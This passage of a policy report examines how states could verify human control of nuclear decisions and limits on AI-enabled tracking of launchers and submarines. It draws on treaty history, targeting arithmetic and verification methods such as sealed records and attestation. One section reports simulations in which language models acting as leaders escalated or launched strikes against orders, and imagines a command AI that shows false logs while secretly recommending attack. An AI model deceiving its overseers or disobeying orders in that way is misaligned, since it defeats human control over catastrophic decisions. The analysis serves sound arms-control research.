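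The great advantage of this scheme is that a state reveals nothing sensitive until the information is old. Altmann suggests a delay of months, and expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. But there would be almost nothing to record for nuclear forces. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and learning after a launch that a computer had ordered it would be little use. Gubrud and Altmann claimed only that such measures would be sufficient for weapons aimed at people and non-strategic targets, and said that strategic weapons might need stronger ones.

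A state could instead seal its records of drills and false alarms with hashes. Inspectors might learn a year later how long an officer took to dismiss an alarm and what evidence the officer used. The hashes would not reveal the records' contents, but their number and timing could show a rival how often the warning centre dealt with an alarm. A hash also could not show that the recorded scene was genuine, since an officer could press the keys for the camera after a computer had made the decision. Altmann says that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

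Inspectors would also have to choose which records to open, and Altmann would let them do so at random or when they had doubts. Random choice is probably safer, because it doesn't involve accusing anyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspected violators, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no state has ever used them.

Cryptographic attestation can detect whether a state has replaced its software after an inspection. The inspector sends a random number to a security chip in the computer. The chip computes a hash of the loaded program, combines it with the random number, and signs the result with a secret key. Because the number is new each time, the state cannot reuse an old answer. If the hash matches that of the approved program, the computer has loaded the same version as before. The inspector could repeat the check every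 hour without seeing any code.

Someone must still have approved the program beforehand, which brings back the problem of hidden functions. Attestation also cannot cover a computer that the state has not declared. Both sides would have to trust the chip, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to defeat such safeguards. An hourly check would require a connection out of the NC3 system, which its owner would see as a way in for hackers.

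Even an honest approval of a machine-learning system might offer little assurance. Lin explains that such a system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot interpret. A signature can show that the numbers are unchanged, but not what the system will do in a new situation.

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could distinguish two similar Soviet missiles by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that no comparable measurement can show whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, and makes this its main objection to present verification methods. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, cite simulations in which language models acting as national decision-makers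 escalated suddenly and, in one study, launched nuclear strikes against orders. No state is known to have given AI that authority, so the simulations are weak evidence of how a model would behave as an adviser to people.

They also imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators flawless security logs and appears to advise restraint, while its actual reasoning leads it to recommend a strike. This case exposes a gap in the sealed-record scheme, because the glass box would preserve the misleading log and inspectors would conclude that a well-informed person had made the decision.

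Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree on which parts of a military AI system they can share for inspection, such as its code, training data, logs and weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned). Sharing the weights would reveal the most but also be the most dangerous, because a rival could run its own copy of the system and search for inputs that fool it. Fujimoto and Benz also propose research into whether limits on computing power could reduce the risks of military AI. Inspectors might be able to measure computing power, but they could not determine from it whether a person or a program makes the final decision.

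### Whether self-interest makes checking unnecessary

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) suggests that states can do without most verification of human control. It argues that political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not want to hand over the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. According to the article, Presidents Biden and Xi found it easy to promise human control in 2024 because they would never have considered anything else. It recommends that arms control focus instead on hypersonic weapons, which leave leaders less time to decide.

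The argument is persuasive for a leader who is safe and in contact with the armed forces, but leaders who feared losing that contact have been willing to give up some control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, and the Soviet Union built Perimetr. These cases show that leaders will trade personal control for a better chance of retaliating, but not that they would delegate to a machine, because both countries delegated to people. A leader who expects an attack on the capital has the strongest reason to make that trade, and in such a crisis a rival would have the least opportunity to check whether humans were still in control.

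Self-interest offers even less protection against bad warnings and advice. A president cannot personally know whether missiles are on their way, and must rely on sensors and the people and programs that interpret them. The Federation of American Scientists says that simple forms of AI are already part of the US early-warning system. This reliance weakens AI Frontiers' argument that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. AI Frontiers also warns that hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten, and that leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear.

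The Soviet Union's experience in the early 1980s shows how a machine can influence leaders who keep control of the launch decision. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. An inspector checking only who could order a launch would have found nothing wrong. Shanahan said in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) that such indirect influence may be a greater danger than giving AI authority over weapons.

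AI Frontiers also doubts that armed forces need AI for nuclear war, because nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. That is true of cities and silos, but not of mobile launchers that have left their garrisons. Even a leader who makes every nuclear decision in person might want software to find those launchers.

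## Restrictions on surveillance of nuclear forces and how each could be checked

An agreement to make launchers and submarines harder to find could limit the sensors that collect data, the activities of the forces that carry those sensors, the software that processes the data, or how commanders use the results. Most of the detailed proposals concern submarines, and most date from the Cold War.

More recent arms control plans largely do not restrict surveillance. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) proposes nine detailed measures for the United States, Russia and China, none of which would limit the surveillance of launchers or submarines. Some of the measures depend on surveillance. For example, the proposed treaty on missile launchers and bombers would rely partly on satellite images to count silos, and its parties would promise not to interfere with each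 other's national technical means.

In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, expected that within 20 or 25 years the main nuclear powers would no longer be able to hide their retaliatory forces. The essay suggests a pledge not to target those forces, exchanges of information about them, and limits on some technologies. It does not specify numerical limits or describe any inspections.

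### Radar satellites

A treaty could cap the number of radar satellites each side operates, or how often they pass over a region. There seems to be no detailed proposal for either. Lieber and Press's model, in which one of 20 satellites passes over about every 29 minutes, gives a starting point for estimating the effect. The table assumes that the gap between passes is inversely proportional to the number of satellites. As before, the launcher moves at 40 km/h and one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km. The attacker has to cover everywhere the launcher could have gone during the gap and the weapon's ten-minute flight.

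| Radar satellites | Gap between passes | Minimum warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 minutes | 74 |
| 40 | 14 minutes | 29 |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 12 |
| 576 | 1 minute | 6 |

Attacking 40 launchers would take nearly 3,000 warheads with 20 satellites, but about 490 with 100. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so on these assumptions the level of a satellite cap could decide whether the attack was possible. Beyond about 100 satellites, adding more helps less because the missile's flight accounts for most of the delay.

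The attacker could do better by firing at each launcher just after a satellite located it, which would take only about five warheads per launcher. With 20 satellites, however, the strikes would be spread over as much as 29 minutes, and crews not yet hit could fire their missiles.

Satellites are fairly easy to count. A rival can track them with telescopes and radars, and can also detect a radar satellite by its transmissions. The satellite's pulses are much stronger when they reach the ground than when their echoes return to orbit, so a state could place receivers in its deployment areas and record each time a radar scanned them. These records could be used to check a limit on how often each side scans those areas, whatever the number of satellites. An attacker could evade the limit by using optical satellites, which transmit no pulses, or by claiming that an ally's satellite had done the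 scanning.

Agreeing on which satellites to limit would be harder, because the same radar satellite can track tanks, warn of an invasion, map sea ice and count missiles for a treaty. Gottemoeller proposes extending the old promise not to interfere with national technical means of verification so that it also covers the new sensor networks. That would protect verification, but it would also forbid a state from jamming a satellite that was tracking its launchers. An exception for targeting would depend on the satellite's purpose, and the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar.

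The simplest way for a state to get around a cap would be to buy images from commercial satellite companies at home or abroad. Gottemoeller notes that commercial networks can return to the same spot several times a day. The state could buy through a front company if necessary, and an order for images of a Siberian forest might look like a timber company's.

Governments can restrict what companies sell, but one foreign competitor can undo the restriction. A 1996 US law bars American companies from selling satellite images of Israel that are sharper than those available from other commercial sources. In 2020 American regulators relaxed the limit because foreign companies were selling sharper images.

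A compulsory delay in releasing commercial satellite images might work better than a limit on their sharpness. After two hours, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be up to 80 km away, and covering the area within that radius would take more than 700 warheads. The same delay would hardly matter to a journalist or a treaty inspector counting silos. It would not stop the government that licensed the company from using the images for targeting, because that government could demand them immediately, but it would stop other buyers.

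### Seabed sensors and attack submarines

In 1973 Bernard Feld and George Rathjens suggested limiting large active sonars fixed to the seabed. At the time, engineers were experimenting with sonars that sent out several megawatts of sound to try to detect submarines hundreds of kilometres away. *SSBN Survivability* (1982), a thesis by the US Navy officer James Hayes, examined this idea and several other proposals for protecting missile submarines.

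A ban on large active sonars would have been easy to check. Building one was a large project that a state could hardly hide, and the other navy would hear it as soon as it operated. But the ban would have done little to protect Soviet submarines, because the United States was already listening for them with SOSUS, its network of passive hydrophones, and had no apparent plans for large active sonars. Hayes still expected Washington to refuse the ban, for fear that it would lead to limits on SOSUS.

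*Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (Regehr, 2018) describes a broader Cold War proposal to confine seabed detectors to areas near a state's own waters and coasts. This would have covered passive sensors and made it harder to detect an SSBN leaving its base. It would also have been much harder to check, because hydrophones make no sound. A rival might see a ship laying cable but be unable to tell whether it was for sensors or telecommunications, and a submarine could install sensors unseen.

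The rule would also suit some countries better than others. Su and colleagues mention reports that China is pursuing an "Underwater Great Wall", a system that could monitor chokepoints and expose an adversary's submarines. China could keep such a network in its own waters, while the United States would have to remove any sensors it had placed near Chinese submarine bases.

Another approach is to limit attack submarines. Feld and Rathjens proposed tying the number each side may have to the number of SSBNs on the other side. A navy with fewer attack submarines than the enemy has SSBNs could not follow all the SSBNs at once, and Feld and Rathjens thought that even two or three attack submarines per SSBN might be few enough.

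In a 1980 MIT thesis, Brian McCue estimated that the United States would need about 455 nuclear attack submarines to follow all 75 Soviet SSBNs covertly. With a specialised active sonar that nobody had built, it would need 142. The United States had 79. Hayes called McCue's figures "somewhat fanciful", partly because they assumed that 300 submarines would wait at sea in case every Soviet SSBN left port together.

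Each side could have checked the limit by satellite, because shipyards are hard to hide. The problem was that the two navies were made up differently. Hayes calculated that a limit of two attack submarines per enemy SSBN would have allowed the United States 124, which was 45 more than it owned. If the count included nuclear submarines that carried cruise missiles, the Soviet Union owned 99 and would have had to scrap a third of them to meet its limit of 66.

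The same ratio would now restrict the United States. Regehr counted 54 American nuclear attack submarines in 2018 and reports that military planners have assumed it takes five to track one SSBN. By Kristensen and Korda's count, Russia has 13 SSBNs and China has six, so tracking all 19 would take 95 attack submarines. A limit of two per SSBN would allow 38, 30 per cent fewer than the United States had in 2018. The US Navy also needs these submarines to protect shipping and aircraft carriers. A state could partly avoid the limit by using uncrewed underwater vehicles, which it could assemble out of sight in an ordinary workshop.

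### Trailing and submarine sanctuaries

The American physicist Richard Garwin proposed banning the use of active sonar to trail ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). An attack submarine that follows an SSBN closely can strike within minutes of an order, so a ban would lengthen the delay between locating an SSBN and attacking it. The SSBN's crew could check compliance because they would hear the sonar pulses of a pursuer a few hundred or a few thousand metres behind.

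An SSBN's crew would probably not hear a pursuer that used only passive sonar. American submarines relied increasingly on passive sonar, so Hayes concluded that a ban on using active sonar against SSBNs would restrict the United States little but might restrict the Soviet navy, whose passive sonar was worse. A captain caught using active sonar could also claim to have mistaken the SSBN for an attack submarine, though Hayes thought this excuse would not work for long.

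Garwin's more ambitious idea, published in 1972, was to bar submarine hunters from large areas of ocean where SSBNs could patrol. These sanctuaries would be much wider than the range of the hunters' sensors and weapons, but small enough not to block shipping routes. During a conventional war, an SSBN could reach its sanctuary safely by travelling on the surface or towing a buoy that identified it.

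A sanctuary would interrupt tracking. If a hunter followed an SSBN to the boundary and stopped there, the SSBN, moving at 10 km/h, could travel 240 km in the next day. If the boundary were straight, it might be anywhere in a half-circle of about 90,000 square km. The hunter's side would have to find it again with sensors that were also supposed to stay outside the sanctuary.

How well a state could verify compliance would depend on where its sanctuary was. McCue pointed out that the state would have easy access to its own sanctuary and could patrol it for intruders. Patrols would work best close to shore. Hayes judged that the Soviet navy could not have detected violations in the open ocean with anything like certainty. Even near the coast, a state would need good sensors to find a quiet intruder, and a state with such sensors has less need of a sanctuary. If it did find an intruder, the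 other side could deny the intrusion.

In March 1982, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed that both countries withdraw their missile submarines from their wide patrol areas and keep them within agreed limits. Garwin's plan, by contrast, let SSBNs leave the sanctuary. The White House rejected Brezhnev's proposal as "entirely self-serving" and said that smaller patrol areas would make American submarines more vulnerable. Hayes suspected that Moscow mainly wanted American missiles further from Soviet shores, where they would take longer to arrive.

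One fear about sanctuaries was that an enemy could bombard the whole area without knowing where the submarines were. McCue calculated that this would take about 15,600 one-megaton explosions in the Sea of Okhotsk, off Russia's Pacific coast, if each destroyed any submarine within 3.5 nautical miles. In 1979 the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze projected that in 1982 the Soviet arsenal would be equivalent to about 8,000 one-megaton explosions and the American arsenal to about 4,300. A large sanctuary was therefore safe from blind bombardment, though it would still give a cheater a smaller area to search.

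Hayes suggested a compromise called "half a sanctuary". American anti-submarine forces would stay out of places where they had few conventional missions, such as the Kara Sea in the Arctic or the northern half of the Sea of Okhotsk. American SSBNs could still patrol anywhere, and the Soviet Union would make a concession elsewhere in return. Soviet submarines would have to travel to the Kara Sea on the surface along an agreed route. Hayes acknowledged that Moscow might not offer much for waters it already felt able to defend.

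The idea came up several more times. In 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed limits on anti-submarine patrols in northern waters. According to Regehr, the physicists Anatoli Diakov and Frank von Hippel suggested in 2009 that American attack submarines stay out of Russia's side of the Arctic. In return, Russia's northern SSBNs would remain in the Arctic. American SSBNs would not patrol in the North Atlantic. The exchange would have benefited both sides because it would also have given both capitals more warning of an attack.

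The US Navy had military reasons to object to a sanctuary. Stefanick (1986) described plans for a war in Europe in which American forces would threaten Soviet SSBNs and possibly their bases. Soviet attack submarines would then have to defend them instead of attacking ships elsewhere. A sanctuary would have freed those submarines for other missions. American officials often said publicly that Moscow expected the West to attack its SSBNs, and Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security 1970 to 1985*, suggests that official American statements may have encouraged this expectation.

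Some of the pressure for sanctuaries came from Americans. An article published by the Naval Submarine League, an association that supports the US submarine force, complained that American arms control advocates had raised the idea in meetings with the Soviet analyst Aleksey Arbatov. Johan Jørgen Holst, an official from Norway, a NATO ally, warned that a Soviet sanctuary in the Barents Sea could weaken his country's part in the alliance's maritime surveillance and perhaps support Soviet claims to seabed resources.

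American policy has not moved towards sanctuaries since then. Regehr quotes a 2018 statement by the commander of US submarine forces that their main role is to "hold the adversary's strategic assets at risk from the undersea". Pranay Vaddi, a co-author of *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* and former senior White House arms control official, discussed the idea in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* in 2026. He said he could imagine countries agreeing in calmer times not to threaten each other's SSBNs, but he doubted that the United States would give up the ability to find them, because its strategy includes attacking enemy nuclear forces in a war.

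Su and colleagues also see a need for fewer underwater encounters. They suggest talks on safe conduct that build on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary 2014 agreement that China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. They do not propose any zones, minimum distances or ways to check compliance.

### Satellites and command networks

The most detailed recent proposal to restrict activities would protect satellites that warn of attack and carry launch orders. Some of these are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator. Others follow elongated Molniya orbits that keep them high over the Northern Hemisphere for much of the time. Acton and colleagues propose that China, Russia and the United States each keep their satellites at least 700 km from those the others have declared in these orbits.

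A state could still move a satellite through another's zone if it gave 24 hours' notice, moved only one at a time and kept it at least 250 km away. In early 2021 the three countries would have had to move only seven geostationary satellites to comply. A satellite would take about a day to get from the edge of a zone to its centre if it used little fuel, or six hours if it burned as much as a communications satellite normally uses in a year to hold its position.

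Each country would use telescopes, radars and its own satellites to check compliance, ideally observing anything near its satellites every two or three hours. Acton and colleagues think the United States can probably do this already but are unsure about Russia and China. The zones would give a satellite's owner time to move it or ask for an explanation, and would make a harmless manoeuvre less likely to look like an attack. Acton and colleagues do not claim that the zones would prevent an attack.

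This proposal would protect the ability to receive warnings and send orders, but it would not hide launchers, because the rule does not cover the satellites that photograph them, which fly much lower. The rule also does not apply to privately owned satellites, so a state could use one to approach a rival's satellite. China and Russia may not want the rule, since Acton and colleagues note that both appear to want the ability to threaten American satellites in the higher orbits it covers.

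A similar rule for computer networks would forbid states from breaking into each other's NC3 systems, even to spy, because a tool used for spying may also be usable for attack. *On the Radar*, which classifies surveillance tools by the dangers they create, gives the example of a cyber exploit that can both identify and disable a rival's network or space systems. An intruder might also learn where launchers are by reading messages to their crews. There seems to be no detailed proposal for such a ban, though the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities covered some interference with command networks in peacetime.

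The owner of a network is best placed to look for intruders but may still miss them. A government that finds one must decide whether to complain, because complaining would show the intruder which methods had failed. The accused government could blame criminals or say it was targeting conventional forces that use the same network. Su and colleagues point out that the United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to set up a communications link for cyber incidents. Such a link could carry a complaint quickly but could not show who was responsible.

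### Software that recognises launchers and submarines

A rule on processing might forbid states from training software to recognise a rival's nuclear launchers or SSBNs, or from running such software on images of deployment areas. There appears to be no detailed proposal for such a rule. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems they find destabilising, which would be an early step towards one. Gottemoeller warns that the limits on hardware in past treaties will not be enough to deal with software.

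The rule could slow an attack considerably if states obeyed it. The largest deployment area that START I allowed was 125,000 square km. If an analyst can search 10 square km of imagery a minute, searching the whole area in ten minutes would take 1,250 analysts. With fewer analysts, the positions they found would be older when a weapon arrived.

Software can do the same job with very little equipment. At a resolution of 25 cm, which commercial radar satellites can provide, an image contains 16 million pixels per square km, or 2 trillion for the whole deployment area. If a detection program performs 250,000 calculations per pixel, which is typical of ordinary object detectors, and a modern AI chip performs 300 trillion calculations a second, one chip would need about 28 minutes to search the image, and 30 chips would need less than a minute. At a resolution of one metre, which might be enough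 to pick out a large vehicle, two chips could finish in under a minute. Telling a launcher from other large trucks would take more computation, but only for the few places the program had flagged.

Thirty chips would fit in one or two cabinets in almost any server room. If a country had 10,000 such sites and inspectors could visit 50 a year, chosen at random, they would have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of reaching the site with the chips, and about a 5 per cent chance over ten years. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring had to catch at least 33 per cent of cheating attempts. That would take 3,300 visits a year, even if inspectors always recognised the program and nobody erased it before they were let in.

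A tip that narrowed the search to 100 sites would raise the yearly chance of detection to 50 per cent. One defector who gave such a tip could therefore be more useful than thousands of random visits, though a state cannot count on having one.

Much of the recent work on verifying AI agreements focuses on systems much larger than recognition software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, two 2025 papers mentioned earlier, mainly address large-scale AI. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, so limits on training can be checked in ways that work poorly for recognition software.

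| Method | Why it suits large training runs | Difficulty with recognition software |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Tens of thousands of chips are hard to divert unnoticed | A few dozen are easy to lose among millions |
| Watching buildings and power use | A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city | One or two cabinets use about as much as a few dozen homes |
| Workload attestation | Declared chips can report which program they ran | An undeclared computer reports nothing |
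| Interviews and whistleblowers | Many employees know about the project | The team can be small, though the commanders who use its results must also know |

Attestation could still be useful where the hardware is hard to replace. Some satellites are believed to analyse images on board. Inspectors could approve the image-analysis software before launch, and attestation could later confirm that the satellite was still running the same version. However, the state could send the raw images to the ground and analyse them on an undeclared computer.

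Sealed records might also help to check restrictions on surveillance. A state could record where it had pointed each satellite and give its rival a hash of the record, then open the record a month later, after the launchers had moved. This would help to check a limit on how often satellites photographed a deployment area, but not what software had done with the photographs. Opening the record would also reveal what else interested the state's intelligence services.

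Even if a state declared its software, inspectors would have to test it on pictures of launchers, preferably hidden ones, to find out whether it recognised them. The rival that owned the launchers would have to supply the pictures, which the first state needs to train better software. The inspectors could keep the pictures on their own equipment, but then the first state would have to run its secret software on a computer that foreigners controlled.

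Passing the test would prove little, because a program that failed to recognise launchers one day could learn to do so the next from new examples, and a state could keep another copy elsewhere. General image models make the rule even harder to define, because developers can adapt a model that sorts trucks for a transport company to look for missile launchers. A ban on every program that developers could adapt this way would affect much civilian software, while a narrower ban would depend on what the developers intended.

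Sanctuary rules are harder to check than limits on satellites, and rules on software are harder still, because breaking them requires less visible activity. A state that exceeds a limit on satellites must build and launch more of them. A state that breaks a sanctuary rule must at least send a submarine or a sensor to a particular place. But it could break a rule on software by copying a file in a room that inspectors have no reason to visit.

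### Promises about use

States could instead keep their sensors and software and promise not to use the results for an attack. Gottemoeller proposes that nuclear states agree not to target each other's second-strike forces. Such a policy statement would be easy to write and would not require any country to give up a satellite. Su and colleagues suggest more narrowly that states ensure they do not use drones and other uncrewed vehicles to target nuclear infrastructure.

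In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin set a discouraging precedent when they promised to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. Crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither side could check what was in the other's computers. The promise was a friendly gesture at a time of good relations, but it gave military planners no reason to change their assumptions.

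A more practical rule would forbid states from passing the tracks of launchers and SSBNs directly to weapons. There seems to be no detailed proposal for this either. If obeying the rule delayed an attack by ten minutes, it would protect launchers as much as the ten-minute human review described earlier. A rival might get some evidence of compliance from watching exercises, since a force that never practises sending live tracks to its missiles may be slow to do so in a war. But armies and navies constantly practise this with conventional targets, and they could use the same links against nuclear ones.

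A promise not to attack NC3 would have similar problems. War plans are secret, so a rival could discover a violation only from a leak or from the attack itself. Many command systems also serve conventional forces, which gives an enemy a reason to attack them even in a conventional war. According to Acton and colleagues, the United States has threatened nuclear retaliation for attacks on its nuclear command systems. That threat may discourage an attack more than an enemy's promise would, but it is very dangerous if the enemy meant to hit only conventional communications.

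Gottemoeller suggests that verifiable limits on technology could make a promise not to target second-strike forces more believable. The satellite zones show how this might work. If states promised not to attack warning satellites and also kept their own satellites 700 km away from them, a close approach would be visible evidence that the promise might be broken. A state that began using its photographs of launchers for targeting would give no equally visible sign.

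Some new weapons can both find and attack a target. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the United States might one day attack mobile launchers with conventional weapons that were already circling nearby. Such a weapon could carry its own sensor, software and explosive, so a rule against passing tracks from sensors to separate weapons would not restrict it. However, it would have to be close to its target, and a state can watch the airspace around its own bases. A minimum distance for armed drones would therefore be easier to check than a promise about what their software would do when it found a launcher.

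## Whether restrictions would make deterrence more stable

Suppose State A and State B solved the verification problems and signed a limit on satellites, patrols or software. The limit would stabilise deterrence only if four claims were true: exposed forces cause instability, the limit makes B's forces less exposed, B believes that it does, and neither state gains more by cheating than by complying.

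### Whether exposed forces cause instability

China's history gives some reason to doubt that restrictions would make deterrence more stable. By Wu's estimates, China's ability to retaliate has long been far from assured, yet it kept its missiles at low readiness and promised never to use them first. Apparently, a state can accept for decades that its nuclear force might not survive an attack.

Wu explains that China relied on the attacker's doubt, which better tracking threatens to remove. China's posture is now changing. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, finds that China's sensors and chain of command are better evidence of this change than its warhead count, and expects graver consequences for stability than the arsenal figures suggest. The timing is consistent with Wu's explanation but does not show that better tracking caused the change. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*,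 attributes much of the nuclear relationship between China and the United States to widening gaps in perception rather than deliberate design, and limiting sensors would not by itself close those gaps.

A surveillance limit would mainly affect two of the six reasons that *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) gives for why a leader might use nuclear weapons first: to pre-empt an attack and to avoid losing the weapons. The other four are to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous capability, to save the state, to win a major victory, and to coerce an opponent. Bunn reports that US agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Nobody was about to destroy Russia's second-strike force, so hiding it better would not have reduced that risk.

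Gottemoeller's *The Standstill Conundrum* raises a different objection, that equal exposure might be stable because building more weapons would achieve little if every state could find every other state's weapons. But the Cold War theory of stable deterrence, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) describes it, relied on societies, rather than weapons, being vulnerable to retaliation, which requires the weapons to be safe from attack. If both sides' weapons are exposed, whoever fires first may escape retaliation, and Gottemoeller accepts that all forces would then face the pressure to "use or lose" that now applies to silos.

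### How much a limit would protect

A surveillance limit would protect only forces that depend on hiding. Stanciuc, summarising a New York Times report in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (2026), writes that China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. Their positions are known. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, calculates that US conventional cruise missiles can destroy silos about as reliably as US nuclear ballistic missiles can, typically well over 90 per cent of the time. An attacker could also cut off command systems, or rely on missile defences to stop any missiles that survive.

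The usual reply is that an attacker has to succeed against all of B's forces. If B's hidden launchers are enough to deter A, it matters less that A can destroy the silos. Missile defences are also a weaker threat to B's deterrent than they seem. A 2025 American Physical Society report, cited by Asia Times, found that the United States had spent over $400 billion on missile defence since 1957 without producing a proven, reliable defence of its territory against intercontinental missiles.

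Even an imperfect limit could make an attacker less confident of destroying every launcher. Suppose A has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of B's 40 launchers, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all 40 is then 67 per cent. If a limit on satellites lowers the chance against each launcher to 95 per cent, A's chance of destroying all 40 falls to 13 per cent, although it would still destroy 38 on average. This benefit largely disappears if A's system tends to find either all the launchers or none. A limit that leaves gaps at different times and places should therefore protect B better than one that makes a single detection program slightly less reliable.

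### Trust and misplaced trust

B does not have to trust the limit completely. In the earlier model, B's loss from waiting and then suffering an attack was 95 with hidden launchers and 180 with exposed ones, and the cost of a war that B started was 90. If q is the probability that the limit is holding when A attacks, B fires first only when its estimate of the chance of an attack exceeds

90 / [95q + 180(1 − q)].

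With no trust, the threshold is 50 per cent. It rises to about 65 per cent if q is one half and 87 per cent if q is nine tenths.

However, the formula requires B to trust that A would be complying if it attacked, and a state preparing to attack is more likely to have cheated. B might be 90 per cent sure that A is complying and still think that, if A did attack, it would probably have cheated. The limit would then change B's decision in a crisis very little, except by making B think an attack less likely.

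B could also trust an agreement too much. In the earlier example, A could find nine in ten of B's launchers, and B could respond by building 100 so that ten would survive. Suppose B instead keeps only 40 launchers and signs a limit meant to leave 30 of them hidden. If A secretly keeps the ability to find 36, only four would survive, and B would have been better off with no agreement. B might stay calm in a crisis because it believed its launchers were safe, but A would know they were not and might be tempted to attack.

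B can reduce this danger by keeping the precautions that it could not restore in time, such as trained crews, camouflage and places to hide. But if B protects itself fully by building 60 more launchers, the agreement no longer restrains the arms race. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. That is sensible advice for a state that can recover from being wrong, but a state that might lose its whole deterrent has more reason to plan for the worst.

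### Damage limitation

Supporters of damage limitation start from the possibility that deterrence will fail. Bunn points out that even a one in a thousand annual chance of nuclear war adds up over time. Over a century it comes to about 9.5 per cent. If war did come, each enemy launcher the United States destroyed before it could fire might save a city, so a government that gave up the means of finding them would be accepting deaths it could have prevented.

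The difficulty is that the means of finding launchers may also make war more likely. Let P be the chance of war and D the expected deaths if it happens, with the subscript 0 for a state without the capability and 1 for the same state with it. The capability saves lives on average only if

P₁ × D₁ < P₀ × D₀.

A counterforce capability that would halve the deaths in a nuclear war is worth having unless it more than doubles the chance of war. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect. Destroying half of an enemy's warheads would probably prevent fewer than half of the deaths if the enemy aimed the rest at the largest cities. But Lieber and Press argue that a counterforce advantage may discourage a rival from starting a conventional war, which would lower the chance of nuclear war.

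In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Peters (2026) argues for abandoning mutual vulnerability altogether, because any two of the three largest nuclear powers could combine against the third and achieve first-strike superiority. Peters favours offensive strike options and missile defence. But a United States that feared a joint Russian and Chinese strike would also have reason to keep its submarines hidden, and a mutual limit on surveillance would help. If American submarines are already very safe, however, Washington would be giving up a real advantage for protection it does not need.

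The formula also shows why cheating would be tempting. If A keeps its capability secret, B has no new reason to fire first, so A can reduce D without B's fear raising P. This is probably the hardest objection to answer. But satellites, exercises and defectors may expose the secret, and A's own leaders, who would know about it, might take greater risks, which would raise P even if B suspected nothing. A also could not use a hidden capability to discourage an invasion or reassure its allies. It could not rehearse a strike on a large scale without risking discovery, so its planners would have to trust a system they had hardly practised using.

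### Who would want a limit

China appears to have the strongest interest in such restrictions. Stanciuc reports that the New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found that military researchers worried AI would help US forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time for American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

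A change of that size would make a mobile launcher much easier to destroy. If the last fix came just before a 15-minute decision and a ten-minute missile flight, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 17 km of that position when the missile arrived. With the 3 km lethal radius used earlier, an attacker would need at least 31 warheads to cover the area. If the decision took 90 seconds, the minimum would fall to seven. The 90-second figure is a Chinese forecast of what the United States could achieve, not evidence that it can, but Beijing may still build its forces around it. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, an American research institute, told the New York Times that the US lead in advanced chips adds to Chinese concern.

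China has an interest in hiding its forces, but it would still be hard to negotiate with. It has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A limit on surveillance might be easier to discuss because it would not cap China's warheads, but China would have to allow some checks and restrain its own efforts to track American submarines.

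Russia also depends on concealment. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow research institute, says that mobile missiles would disperse over wide areas in a period of threat, often under forest cover, while submarines patrol 200 to 500 miles from the coast. It also says that Americans have always been tempted to keep some submarines "at a pistol shot". Russia would therefore gain from limits on radar satellites and on submarines near its coast. Brezhnev's and Gorbachev's sanctuary proposals fit this interest, though they also served Soviet military aims that had little to do with stability.

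The United States would give up the most under such restrictions. It might become more interested in them if it came to rely on its own mobile missiles or began to lose confidence in its submarines.

Britain and France keep all or most of their nuclear weapons at sea, so a breakthrough in detecting submarines would endanger them more than it would Russia or China. They might welcome limits on detection technology, but they also benefit from American tracking of Russian submarines. *The Standstill Conundrum* suggests they may be glad to help the United States develop better sensors.

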